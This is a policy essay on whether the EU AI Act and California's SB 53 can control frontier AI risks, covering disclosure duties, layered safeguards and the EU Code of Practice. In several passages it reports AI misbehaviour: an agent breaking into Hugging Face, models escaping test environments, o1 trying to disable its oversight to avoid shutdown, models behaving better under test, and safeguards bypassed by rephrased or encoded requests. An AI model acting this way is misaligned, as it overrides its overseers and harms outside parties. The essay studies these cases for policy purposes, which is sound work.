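# Can transparency rules and guardrails control the risks of frontier AI? The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the limits of the approach

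## Frontier AI, its risks and the ways a law can address them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, such as writing software or answering questions about virology, and other companies can build it into their own products. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop frontier models. Governments have started to regulate these developers because the abilities that make a model useful could also help someone do harm on a very large scale, and because a model acting on its own might do harm that nobody intended.

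The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) both require frontier developers to publish or report how they manage severe risks. The AI Act also requires them to assess and reduce those risks. Neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. Whether these fairly light rules can control the risks is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on which risk is meant and what counts as control.

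The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the law firm Cooley. That September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill on frontier models. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models, followed in July 2025. Those duties took effect in August, and Newsom signed SB 53 in September. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU duties through its AI Office.

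In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, meaning AI in products and services where a failure could damage somebody's health, safety or rights, but mostly did not postpone the rules for frontier models. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) calls the common description of the Omnibus as a postponement of the whole law incomplete. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The EU explained in the recitals of the Omnibus that it postponed these rules because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that have to apply the rules.

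A recruitment tool can count as high-risk even if it runs on a small, old model. A separate chapter of the Act covers frontier models, based on what a model could do rather than how it is used. The delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over frontier developers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out while the Omnibus was still under negotiation.

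### From training to release

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which surveys evidence published before December 2025, divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it (its "weights") to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, developers reward good answers, penalise bad ones and keep testing until the model meets their specification. They then build the model into a product, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, adding a chat window, web access and often a filter for harmful requests. The fifth stage is release, and the sixth is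 monitoring and updates. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A law can apply at any of these points. Training is a convenient one because computation is easy to count. Both the AI Act and SB 53 use the total amount of training computation, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), to identify frontier models. This measure is rough and becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that recent improvements came increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer while it answers, and computation used while answering doesn't count toward the training total. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reportedly fine-tuned one of its models in this way for about $10,000, not counting pre-training.

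Many of the AI Act's duties start from "placing on the market", when a developer first makes a model available in the EU. Some start sooner. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Companies also run models internally for research, coding and tests, before release or with no release planned, and a duty that begins at release does not address problems a model causes while it is still inside the company. Bengio and colleagues single out internal use as an area outsiders know particularly little about.

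Control over a model also depends on how it is released. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor its use, change it or switch it off. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run them privately and alter them, and nobody can recall the copies. The Commission can make a developer withdraw a model, but for an open-weight model the withdrawal will usually come too late.

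### Four risks

One worry is that a model could help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Making a weapon also takes equipment, regulated materials and laboratory skill, which remain obstacles. Researchers use uplift studies to try to measure how much a model helps. These compare people who have access to the model with people who have only the internet. Weapons work could break laws and treaties, so the studies often use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Early studies found little or no effect, but they had few participants and tested models that soon went out of date. A later study found substantial help. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards because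 they could not rule the danger out.

The risk of cyberattack is better documented. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it act on a computer with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminal groups and attackers with links to governments already use general-purpose models, mainly to carry out familiar attacks faster and on a larger scale. Defenders can also use AI to find and patch vulnerabilities first, and at the end of 2025 it was unclear whether attackers or defenders gained more. Some observers have since become more alarmed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports an open letter to EU leaders whose supporters, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that the newest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, have acquired dangerous abilities for cyberattack.

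In their report, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A system would need certain abilities (hiding its behaviour, carrying out long plans, resisting countermeasures), a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the chance. Expert opinion ranges from dismissing the risk to fearing human extinction. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities.

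In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI development. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, describes it as the first known case of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation, and quotes experts who said it illustrated both cyberattack and loss of control. It was not loss of control by the strict definition, which requires the loss to be irreversible. But a capable agent attacked an outside company without its developer having foreseen it, and a definition that excludes such cases is not much use to a regulator who wants a warning.

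The fourth risk is that AI speeds up its own development. A developer's coding agents might write and test much of the software for its next model. If that model codes better, it shortens the work on the one after. Some studies up to 2025 found that programmers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20–30% faster on average, and AI companies employ many programmers. Bengio and colleagues describe this feedback loop as one way progress could accelerate dramatically before 2030, though they also think a plateau is plausible. Faster progress is a risk because it would bring the other three sooner, leaving less time to test models, build defences or amend laws. Uuk notes that by November 2026 the AI Office had presented a review of technical developments, including automated AI research, to the Act's Advisory Forum.

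Neither law uses exactly this list. The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause in the EU. The examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, as well as harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, but not AI that accelerates AI research. SB 53 uses a narrower term, "catastrophic risk", which covers only the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

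### What a law can require

Lawmakers have roughly seven tools for such risks. In order of force, from the mildest:

1. Disclosure to the public. The developer must publish something, and then it is up to customers, journalists, researchers and investors to react. The AI Act, for instance, requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content it used in training.
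2. Reporting to a regulator. Here the developer can hand over details that it would never publish, because they are trade secrets or because they would help an attacker. The duty to notify the Commission of a new frontier model belongs here, and so do duties to report accidents.
3. A duty to assess and reduce risk. This goes beyond information and reaches conduct: the developer has to look for dangers and do something about the ones it finds. How much it must do is often left vague.
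4. Independent audit. Somebody outside the company checks whether its account is true. The open letter that Uuk reports complains that the EU's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify it.
5. Approval before release. The developer may not sell until an authority or an accredited body says yes. The AI Act has something close to this for some high-risk systems, which need an outside assessment before they go on the market. It has nothing of the kind for frontier models.
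6. Liability after harm. A court can order the developer to pay the people it has hurt. Nobody needs to have foreseen the danger, but somebody has to prove who caused the damage, and the company has to be able to pay for it.
7. Prohibition. Some things a developer may not do at all. By the count in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview the Act bans nine practices, social scoring among them, and a breach can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

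The order is only approximate. Liability is hard to place in it, because the prospect of a ruinous lawsuit may influence a company more than an audit does, or hardly at all if the company expects to be bankrupt by then anyway. Enforcement can also change the ranking. The AI Act backs its duties for frontier developers with powers to demand information, access and evaluate a model, require measures against a risk, fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A reporting duty with a credible threat of recall may constrain a company more than an approval system whose staff cannot understand the application. On paper, though, SB 53 relies mainly on the first two tools, and the AI Act adds the third.

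### Guardrails and control

People in this debate use the word "guardrail" for two things. It can mean a limit that a law sets on developers, such as a ban or a duty to reduce risk. It can also mean a technical safeguard that engineers build into or around a model, such as training that makes it refuse certain requests, a filter on its inputs or outputs, or software that monitors for suspicious use. A company can have excellent technical safeguards that no law requires, or safeguards that anyone can get around even though the law is strict.

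One of the Omnibus's new bans shows how legal and technical limits can depend on each other. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act prohibits systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Legal 500, a developer can break this rule even with a system designed for something else, if users can foreseeably get such images from it without much technical effort and it lacks adequate safeguards. The ban therefore partly requires technical safeguards, and a regulator applying it has to judge whether those safeguards are adequate.

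It is hard to judge how well safeguards work. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks on them have become more difficult, but that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Developers respond by layering several safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses. This works less well for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Some dangerous software is also not frontier AI. One survey of 375 specialised AI tools for biology found that only 3% had any safeguards, and rules for frontier developers largely do not cover such tools.

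"Control" is also ambiguous. If someone tries to get a model's help with a dangerous pathogen, control could mean preventing the harm, because the model refuses or a filter blocks the answer. It could mean detecting the attempt early, because the developer's monitoring flags the account. It could mean limiting the damage, because the developer closes the account and a company that makes synthetic DNA screens and rejects the order. Or it could mean learning from the case, by reporting it to the regulator and other developers so that better filters are in place when someone else tries the same thing.

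A fair assessment of the AI Act and SB 53 has to include all four. Bengio and colleagues expect that risk management will fail to prevent some incidents, so any law would fail a standard of no harm at all, while a standard of learning alone would be far too easy to meet. The importance of each of the four also depends on the risk. Developers and regulators can learn a great deal from a break-in noticed within days, but very little of use from a loss of control that nobody can reverse.

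## The theory: why disclosure and layered protection might reduce risk

Lawmakers who pass a disclosure law accept that they don't yet know which stricter rules would work, and they hope that information from developers will help them find out. The fullest statement of this argument is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by a group of academics whom Newsom asked for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. They took no position on any particular bill, but SB 53 follows the approach they described.

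### What governments don't know

Frontier developers know far more about their models than governments do. A developer has full test results, records of how people use the model and staff who watched it train, while a legislator has the finished product and whatever the company chose to publish. Bommasani and colleagues looked at what can happen when such a gap lasts, using examples from older industries. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, while paying for public statements that stressed doubt. Energy companies modelled global warming fairly accurately between the 1960s and the 1980s, but told the public that the science was uncertain. The group cautioned that AI companies may not share these motives.

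Governments also face a problem of timing, which an earlier international report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called the "evidence dilemma". Rules written early, on little evidence, may turn out to be useless or aimed at the wrong thing, but rules written once the evidence is in may come too late, particularly if abilities jump from one model to the next. Bommasani and colleagues suggest starting with rules that mainly produce evidence, such as requirements for public disclosure, access for outside researchers and accident reports. These rules would let lawmakers learn of a large risk sooner and know more about how to respond, while adding only some paperwork if the risk turns out to be small. The approach is worthwhile if the evidence arrives before the harm and lawmakers then act on it.

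The slogan for this approach is "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, explains how it works. Lawmakers trust companies to design their own risk management, since the companies have much of the expertise, and to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. Bommasani and colleagues emphasize the checking. They call transparency "necessary but insufficient" because tobacco companies misled the public even when independent studies were available.

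Several people who worked on the Carnegie guide have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject. Carnegie lists Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 report, as now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the guide's advisers, as now at OpenAI. Michael Chen has gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53. Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins are at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Carnegie says they did the work before they moved, and the moves don't make the argument wrong. But the moves show how few people work on these questions, which affects how much weight to give their agreement.

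### From a test result to a changed decision

Disclosure reduces risk only if five steps all succeed. If a new model can break into well-defended computer networks, for example, the developer has to measure that ability and report the findings truthfully. Someone competent has to read the report and be able to act on it, and the developer has to change course as a result. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are illustrative, but they show why lawmakers gain little by perfecting one step and neglecting another.

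The two laws supply different links:

| Link | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer measures the risk | Duty to evaluate the model and assess risks | Duty to publish a method of assessment, which the developer chooses, and to follow it |
| It reports truthfully | The AI Office can demand information and access to the model | Penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers, but no routine check |
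| Someone competent reads the report | The AI Office | The public for some documents, the Office of Emergency Services for others |
| The reader can act | The Commission can require measures, impose fines or order a recall | The Attorney General can sue over a breach, but no official can stop a model |
| The developer changes course | Duty to reduce the risk | The developer's own commitments, plus outside pressure |

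Disclosure rules do not guarantee that risks get measured, because developers can disclose only what they know. Bommasani and colleagues doubt that developers alone can fully understand a technology that is spreading so fast. They want outside evaluators partly because thousands of people with different backgrounds will find problems that an internal team misses. A company that must report the dangers it finds also has a reason not to look very hard, so a duty to report needs to be paired with a duty to investigate, as it is in the AI Act. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, a written policy on which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a danger level. Because the framework is legally binding, a company may word it vaguely.

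Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement has to start from press reports, whistleblowers' tips or the Attorney General's suspicions. So SB 53 in its original form relied mostly on trusting developers to be truthful. In September 2026 California passed two laws to regulate AI auditors, but according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither requires a developer to get an audit.

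The third link is fragile in California for a different reason. The California Legislature exempted incident reports and developers' assessments of internal-use risks from the state's public records law. This keeps sensitive details from attackers, but it also prevents journalists and academics from analyzing the documents when an agency lacks the staff to understand them. David Evan Harris of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, interviewed by Nebhnani in *Is this the Ceiling or the Beginning?*, thinks SB 53's effectiveness will depend on whether state agencies build the capacity to understand what they receive.

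Somebody must also be able to act on what developers disclose. A developer that accurately reports an alarming result and follows its own framework hasn't broken SB 53. Violations carry a penalty of at most $1 million each, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The heaviest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so a single maximum penalty would cost such a company less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. The AI Act's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover would come to more than $15 million for the same company.

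Outside pressure might make up for some of this. Bommasani and colleagues expect a "race to the top", in which companies adopt good practices because customers and critics would notice if they didn't. They also expect companies with poor practices to face more lawsuits once those practices are visible. This seems plausible for ordinary product failures, but less convincing for a catastrophe whose victims never bought the product, because the customers who choose the model don't bear most of the risk.

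### Layered safeguards and shared flaws

Unlike a chain, which fails when one link fails, layered technical safeguards fail only when all of them do. A developer might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, filter the model's answers and monitor each conversation with a separate program. If each safeguard misses 10% of the harmful attempts that reach it, then of 1,000 attempts, 100 get past the first, 10 get past the second and 1, or 0.1%, gets past the third.

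That result depends on independence: an attempt that fools the first safeguard must be no more likely than any other to fool the second. Now suppose that one shared flaw defeats all three in 5% of cases. Perhaps all three rely on similar language models, and none of them understands a request written in some obscure code. In the other 95% of cases they work as before. The share that gets through is then

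0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.051,

or about 5.1%, which is roughly fifty times as much. A developer could easily overlook this. If it tested each safeguard separately, it would see a miss rate of 14.5% instead of 10%, which looks like a modest decline. It would have to test all three together to notice that the layering had mostly stopped working.

Adding more safeguards with the same flaw hardly helps. A fourth lowers the share of attempts that get through only from 5.1% to 5.0%. A fourth that also misses 10% of attempts but doesn't share the flaw lowers it to about 0.5%. Even a safeguard that misses half of all attempts would halve the share that get through, provided that it fails for different reasons. Screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA is valuable because it doesn't depend on a language model recognising a dangerous conversation.

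The calculation overstates the protection because it treats attempts as random, while real attackers try again. At 0.1% per attempt, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so developers need to detect and block people who keep trying. And an attacker who finds the shared flaw will use it every time. Other companies' models may have the same flaw. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which prompts that broke one language model's safeguards also worked on many others. They want channels through which anyone who finds a flaw can alert every developer it might affect. This disclosure supports layered protection because one company's report can lead another to fix the same flaw.

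Layers of oversight can share flaws too. Models can often tell when someone is testing them, as Bommasani and colleagues note, and a model that behaves better under test could give the same false reassurance to a developer's own testers, an outside evaluator and a regulator. Money is another shared cause of failure. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports a California lawmaker's concern that evaluators work under contract to the companies they evaluate. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

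### Is this simply what regulation will look like?

Another, more practical argument for these laws is that legislatures will pass them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine approaches to frontier AI as they stood in June 2026. They are six bills from American states, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, companies' voluntary commitments in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. In all nine, developers write a safety framework, publish it at least in part, assess risks and reduce them.

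Stricter proposals mostly failed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, but none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included this requirement. New York legislators removed a clause from their bill that would have banned developers from deploying high-risk models. Early drafts of the California and New York laws required outside evaluation, but legislators dropped this, though Illinois kept the requirement. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with other states moving quickly towards California's mild version once the state had settled on it.

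Low cost helps explain the pattern. Companies already produce much of the information for their own use, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, so sharing it costs them relatively little. CSIS cites a 2025 comparison by Oxford researchers that found considerable agreement between companies' existing frameworks and the Code of Practice. Rules that resemble what an industry already does are easier for it to accept.

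This was a sound forecast in June 2026, but it is a weak reason to think the rules are sufficient. The measures that survived are the ones nobody powerful objected to, and CSIS calls them the "minimum common denominator". The agreement also didn't come from nine separate groups of people. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group for the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was vice-chair of another working group. The same few companies lobbied everywhere. Agreement among the nine is therefore much weaker evidence than nine independent judgements would be, just as three filters that share a flaw give less protection than three that fail independently.

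A law that requires what careful companies already do can still be useful, because it also covers careless ones and makes it harder for a company to drop a promise when a competitor gets ahead. But it adds little where the careful companies' practice is itself inadequate. CSIS uses the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyberattack abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release it publicly and gave access only to selected organisations. CSIS argues that no authority could have compelled that decision and that another company might have decided differently.

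The forecast also quickly became outdated. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, including by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attacks on outsiders. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations Newsom published in November for state safety standards, mandatory independent oversight and an emergency power to shut models down. CSIS had written only months earlier that the shutdown idea had lost traction. These are still proposals, and the legislature may weaken them as it has weakened others. But recent events evidently influence what legislators will accept, and a series of AI break-ins changed it within half a year.

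### Three ways for disclosure to fail

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three fallacies in disclosure rules. Five of its ten authors, including Bommasani, also worked on the California report, so the criticism comes from people who favour transparency. The paper is about training data, specifically the summaries that the AI Act and California's AB 2013 require developers to publish. Its points apply only partly to safety disclosures.

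The first fallacy, which they call the specification gap, is that the law requires information that can't achieve its stated purpose. AB 2013 makes developers say whether their training data includes personal information, but a general description doesn't let someone look up whether a company trained a model on her records. Safety frameworks have a similar gap. They describe how a company intends to judge danger, but a reader who wants to know whether a particular model is dangerous needs the test results and ideally access to the model. SB 53 narrows the gap by also requiring developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of its safety assessment results.

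The enforcement gap is the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone can check. Training data is especially hard to check, because a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, and questioning the model won't show whether people consented to the use of their data. Dangerous abilities are easier to check. An evaluator with proper access can repeat a test and see whether the model fails to produce a working cyberattack, though a failure doesn't prove that nobody could get one out of it. Companies' internal use of models is about as hard to check as training data, because outsiders have no access to an unreleased model and can't easily find out whether managers overruled the safety staff.

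Shen and colleagues' last category is the impact gap, where companies publish accurate information and nothing changes. Part of the evidence for it concerns consumers, who mostly don't read or understand what companies must tell them. That matters less here, since the intended readers of a report on biological weapons risk are specialists and officials. But there may be too few of those officials, or they may lack the expertise or power to respond. Some critics go further and describe "transparency washing", in which disclosure gives the appearance of reform and so protects companies from actual reform. Bommasani and colleagues reply that public disclosure lets journalists, researchers and governments hold companies to account together, and that governments should have a concrete plan for analysing what they receive and basing decisions on it. Their reply is fair, but they concede most of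 the criticism by calling for a plan, because disclosure without one produces only paperwork.

### A floor or a ceiling

A related worry is that a mild law will replace a stronger one. Nebhnani, a public policy student at Georgetown University, writes that transparency becomes a ceiling when disclosures neither change behaviour nor lead officials to act. Cigarette warnings are a precedent. Tobacco companies lobbied for the one-line warning that appeared on American packets from 1966, and against stronger warnings such as the skull and crossbones that a South Dakota bill would have required. Bommasani and colleagues add that weak federal rules then overrode state efforts to do more.

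Something similar could happen with AI. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal law that uses the same core measures as the state laws and would block state laws on AI development for three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes using SB 53 as the national standard for this kind of reason, and quotes Newsom's admission that the bill "does a little, not enough".

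California's record so far suggests that disclosure rules need not be the limit of regulation. Within fourteen months of signing SB 53, Newsom had signed the auditor laws and published the November recommendations. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation, and that Newsom asked Congress to treat the state's framework as a minimum. Ziosi and her co-authors also say that SB 53 should not be the final step. It is harder to credit disclosure with the change, because the governor's announcement cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems, but nothing that officials learned from a published safety framework.

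### Harm that nobody can undo

Learning from accidents is of little use where the first one might be irreversible, as with a loss of control. Bommasani and colleagues answer that evidence need not come from observed harm. Nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. Energy companies forecast warming decades ahead, and AI developers can run simulations and hostile tests. In one such test, OpenAI's o1 model tried to switch off its own oversight in 5% of cases when it had information suggesting that it would otherwise be shut down. Near misses also provide evidence. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did limited and recoverable damage, and gave regulators some evidence of what agents might do on a larger scale.

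This is a good answer to the claim that warnings are impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone will heed them. The historical cases in the California report are rather discouraging on that point. Researchers had published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer by the early 1950s, more than a decade before the first warning label, which was weak. In 1988, after years of warnings about poor security, a graduate student's program spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of all computers on the internet in a day. The government prosecuted the student, but the underlying weaknesses remained. In both cases much of the evidence was public, but people failed to act on it.

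AI leaves less time for this. Fifteen months passed between the veto of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect in California, and developers released several generations of models in that time. A report on a risk that could become irreversible within weeks is useful only if its recipient already has the power to intervene. The European Commission has this power on paper, but California has only a recommendation to create one.

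## What the EU AI Act requires of frontier developers

The AI Act divides general-purpose models into two tiers. Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market must document it. Developers of the most capable models must also look for large-scale dangers and reduce the ones they find. The Act covers these duties in a few fairly general articles, and most of the detail comes from the Code of Practice.

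### Duties for every general-purpose model

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model falls within the lower tier if it can generate language and its developer used more than 10²³ FLOP to train it. This is a working rule from the Commission's guidelines. Under the same guidelines, a smaller version that a developer produces from a large general-purpose model also counts as general-purpose, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

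The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which like its other pages on the Act includes the amendments of July 2026, lists four duties for these developers:

1. Write technical documentation and keep it up to date. It has to cover how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and the AI Office and national authorities can ask to see it.
2. Give information to companies that build the model into their own products, so that they understand what it can and can't do and can meet their own legal duties.
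3. Adopt a copyright policy, which must include a way to recognise and respect copyright holders' refusals to let others mine their works.
4. Publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

Only the fourth requires developers to publish anything. The first two don't apply to open-source models whose parameters, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model poses a systemic risk. So a developer can't avoid the heavier paperwork by making a frontier model open-source.

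None of these duties requires a developer to make its model any safer. That comes with the second tier.

### Which models pose a systemic risk

A model belongs to the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. Officials can't test every model against that standard, so the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

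Ten thousand specialised chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would together reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. A developer that has rented the chips and planned the run can make this calculation before training starts, which affects when its duties begin.

The definition is relative to the most advanced models of the day, but the threshold is fixed at 10²⁵. As training runs grow, more models pass it without being close to the most advanced. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation and says the figure is under review.

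The developer of a model above the threshold can contest the presumption that it poses systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must send its arguments with its notification and show that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. Technology's Legal Edge adds that the arguments must concern what the model can do. If they don't convince the Commission, the model stays in the upper tier.

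A model below the computation threshold can also enter that tier if the Commission designates it. The Commission may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and every six months after that. The power to designate matters because developers increasingly improve models in ways that add little to the training total. Since the legal test is capability, and computation only creates a presumption, a developer that knows its smaller model matches the leaders should notify the Commission without waiting for a designation. It might not do so, however, because at that stage nobody else may know how capable the model is.

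### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The developer of a model in the upper tier must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The Act gives little guidance on how much testing or risk reduction is enough. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects of frontier developers.

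The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for these developers. Following the Code is evidence of compliance with the Act, but not conclusive. The nine people who led the drafting groups came from outside the Commission. One of them, Marta Ziosi, was later lead author of the Carnegie guide to SB 53.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Most of the others are smaller firms, and the safety chapter is relevant only to those with a model in the upper tier. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list.

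A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties, but it must show the Commission that it meets them through "alternative adequate means", as xAI must for transparency and copyright. It can devise its own method, but officials will probably compare that method with the Code, since they have no other detailed standard. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

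### From the safety framework to the tests

A signatory first writes a safety framework that describes how it will assess and limit risks, which events during a model's life will trigger extra tests, and what safeguards it will need at each danger level. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest danger level any of its models has reached, though it can give a range of dates or a probability. Regulators seldom get this kind of warning from an industry. The company must give the AI Office access to the unredacted framework within five business days of approving it internally. It then reviews the framework at least once a year, or sooner if something goes wrong or nearly does.

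For each model, the developer next works out which systemic risks it poses. Samwald and colleagues made four of them compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattack
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The developer must also consider other dangers, such as those to infrastructure, mental health or democracy, and include any that turn out to be systemic.

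The Code defines loss of control more broadly than the *International AI Safety Report* does. Its definition covers even a temporary loss of people's ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A developer therefore can't dismiss an escaped agent as irrelevant just because someone eventually stopped it. The Code treats AI that accelerates AI research only as a possible source of other risks, but its definition of loss of control expressly includes cases that arise because a model improves itself or creates other models.

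The developer then analyses the risk by writing scenarios of how the harm might happen, gathering outside information, testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or just a label such as "moderate" or "critical". Allowing labels is understandable, since nobody has good statistics on AI-assisted pandemics. But a regulator can't easily compare one company's "moderate" with another's, or find out later that an estimate was wrong.

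The Code is much more exact about the tests. A weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless, for example if the testers give it too little time, don't connect it to the right tools or count its refusals as inability. So testers must get at least as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could. If a criminal group could retrain the model and connect it to hacking software, the testers must do that too. They must have access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and they must guard against the model deliberately doing badly because it recognises the test. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and testing methods. The developer must also test its own safeguards by attacking them, to the extent that its case for release depends on them.

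### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The European rules clearly go beyond transparency at this point, because a signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment. As necessary, it must also hold the model back, restrict it, or withdraw it if it has already been released. SB 53 contains no general rule of this kind.

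But the developer also decides what "acceptable" means. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. It must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why this method keeps it acceptable. Neither the Code nor the Act's rules for the upper tier of models sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

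Two companies could both follow the Code and still make different decisions about releasing models with the same dangerous capability. Suppose each finds that its new model can guide a biology graduate through most of the steps in making a known pathogen. One company's framework might allow release at this level with filters and account monitoring, while the other's rules out release altogether.

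This freedom has some limits. The developer must include a safety margin that accounts for the chance that its tests missed something, that the model will improve after the assessment, or that people will get around its safeguards. It must also give the AI Office its reasons in writing. A company would have trouble justifying absurdly high tiers, and if it raised a tier just before a launch, it would have to record how and why the framework had changed.

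However, the standard for reasonable conduct comes largely from the industry. Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as whatever methods the developers of these models accept as best. They often ask for the "state of the art", which is supposed to go further and includes academic research as well as what companies do. This should stop a developer from falling far behind its peers. It is less useful if all of them accept too much risk, and the law sets no numerical limit on risk that a regulator could cite in that case.

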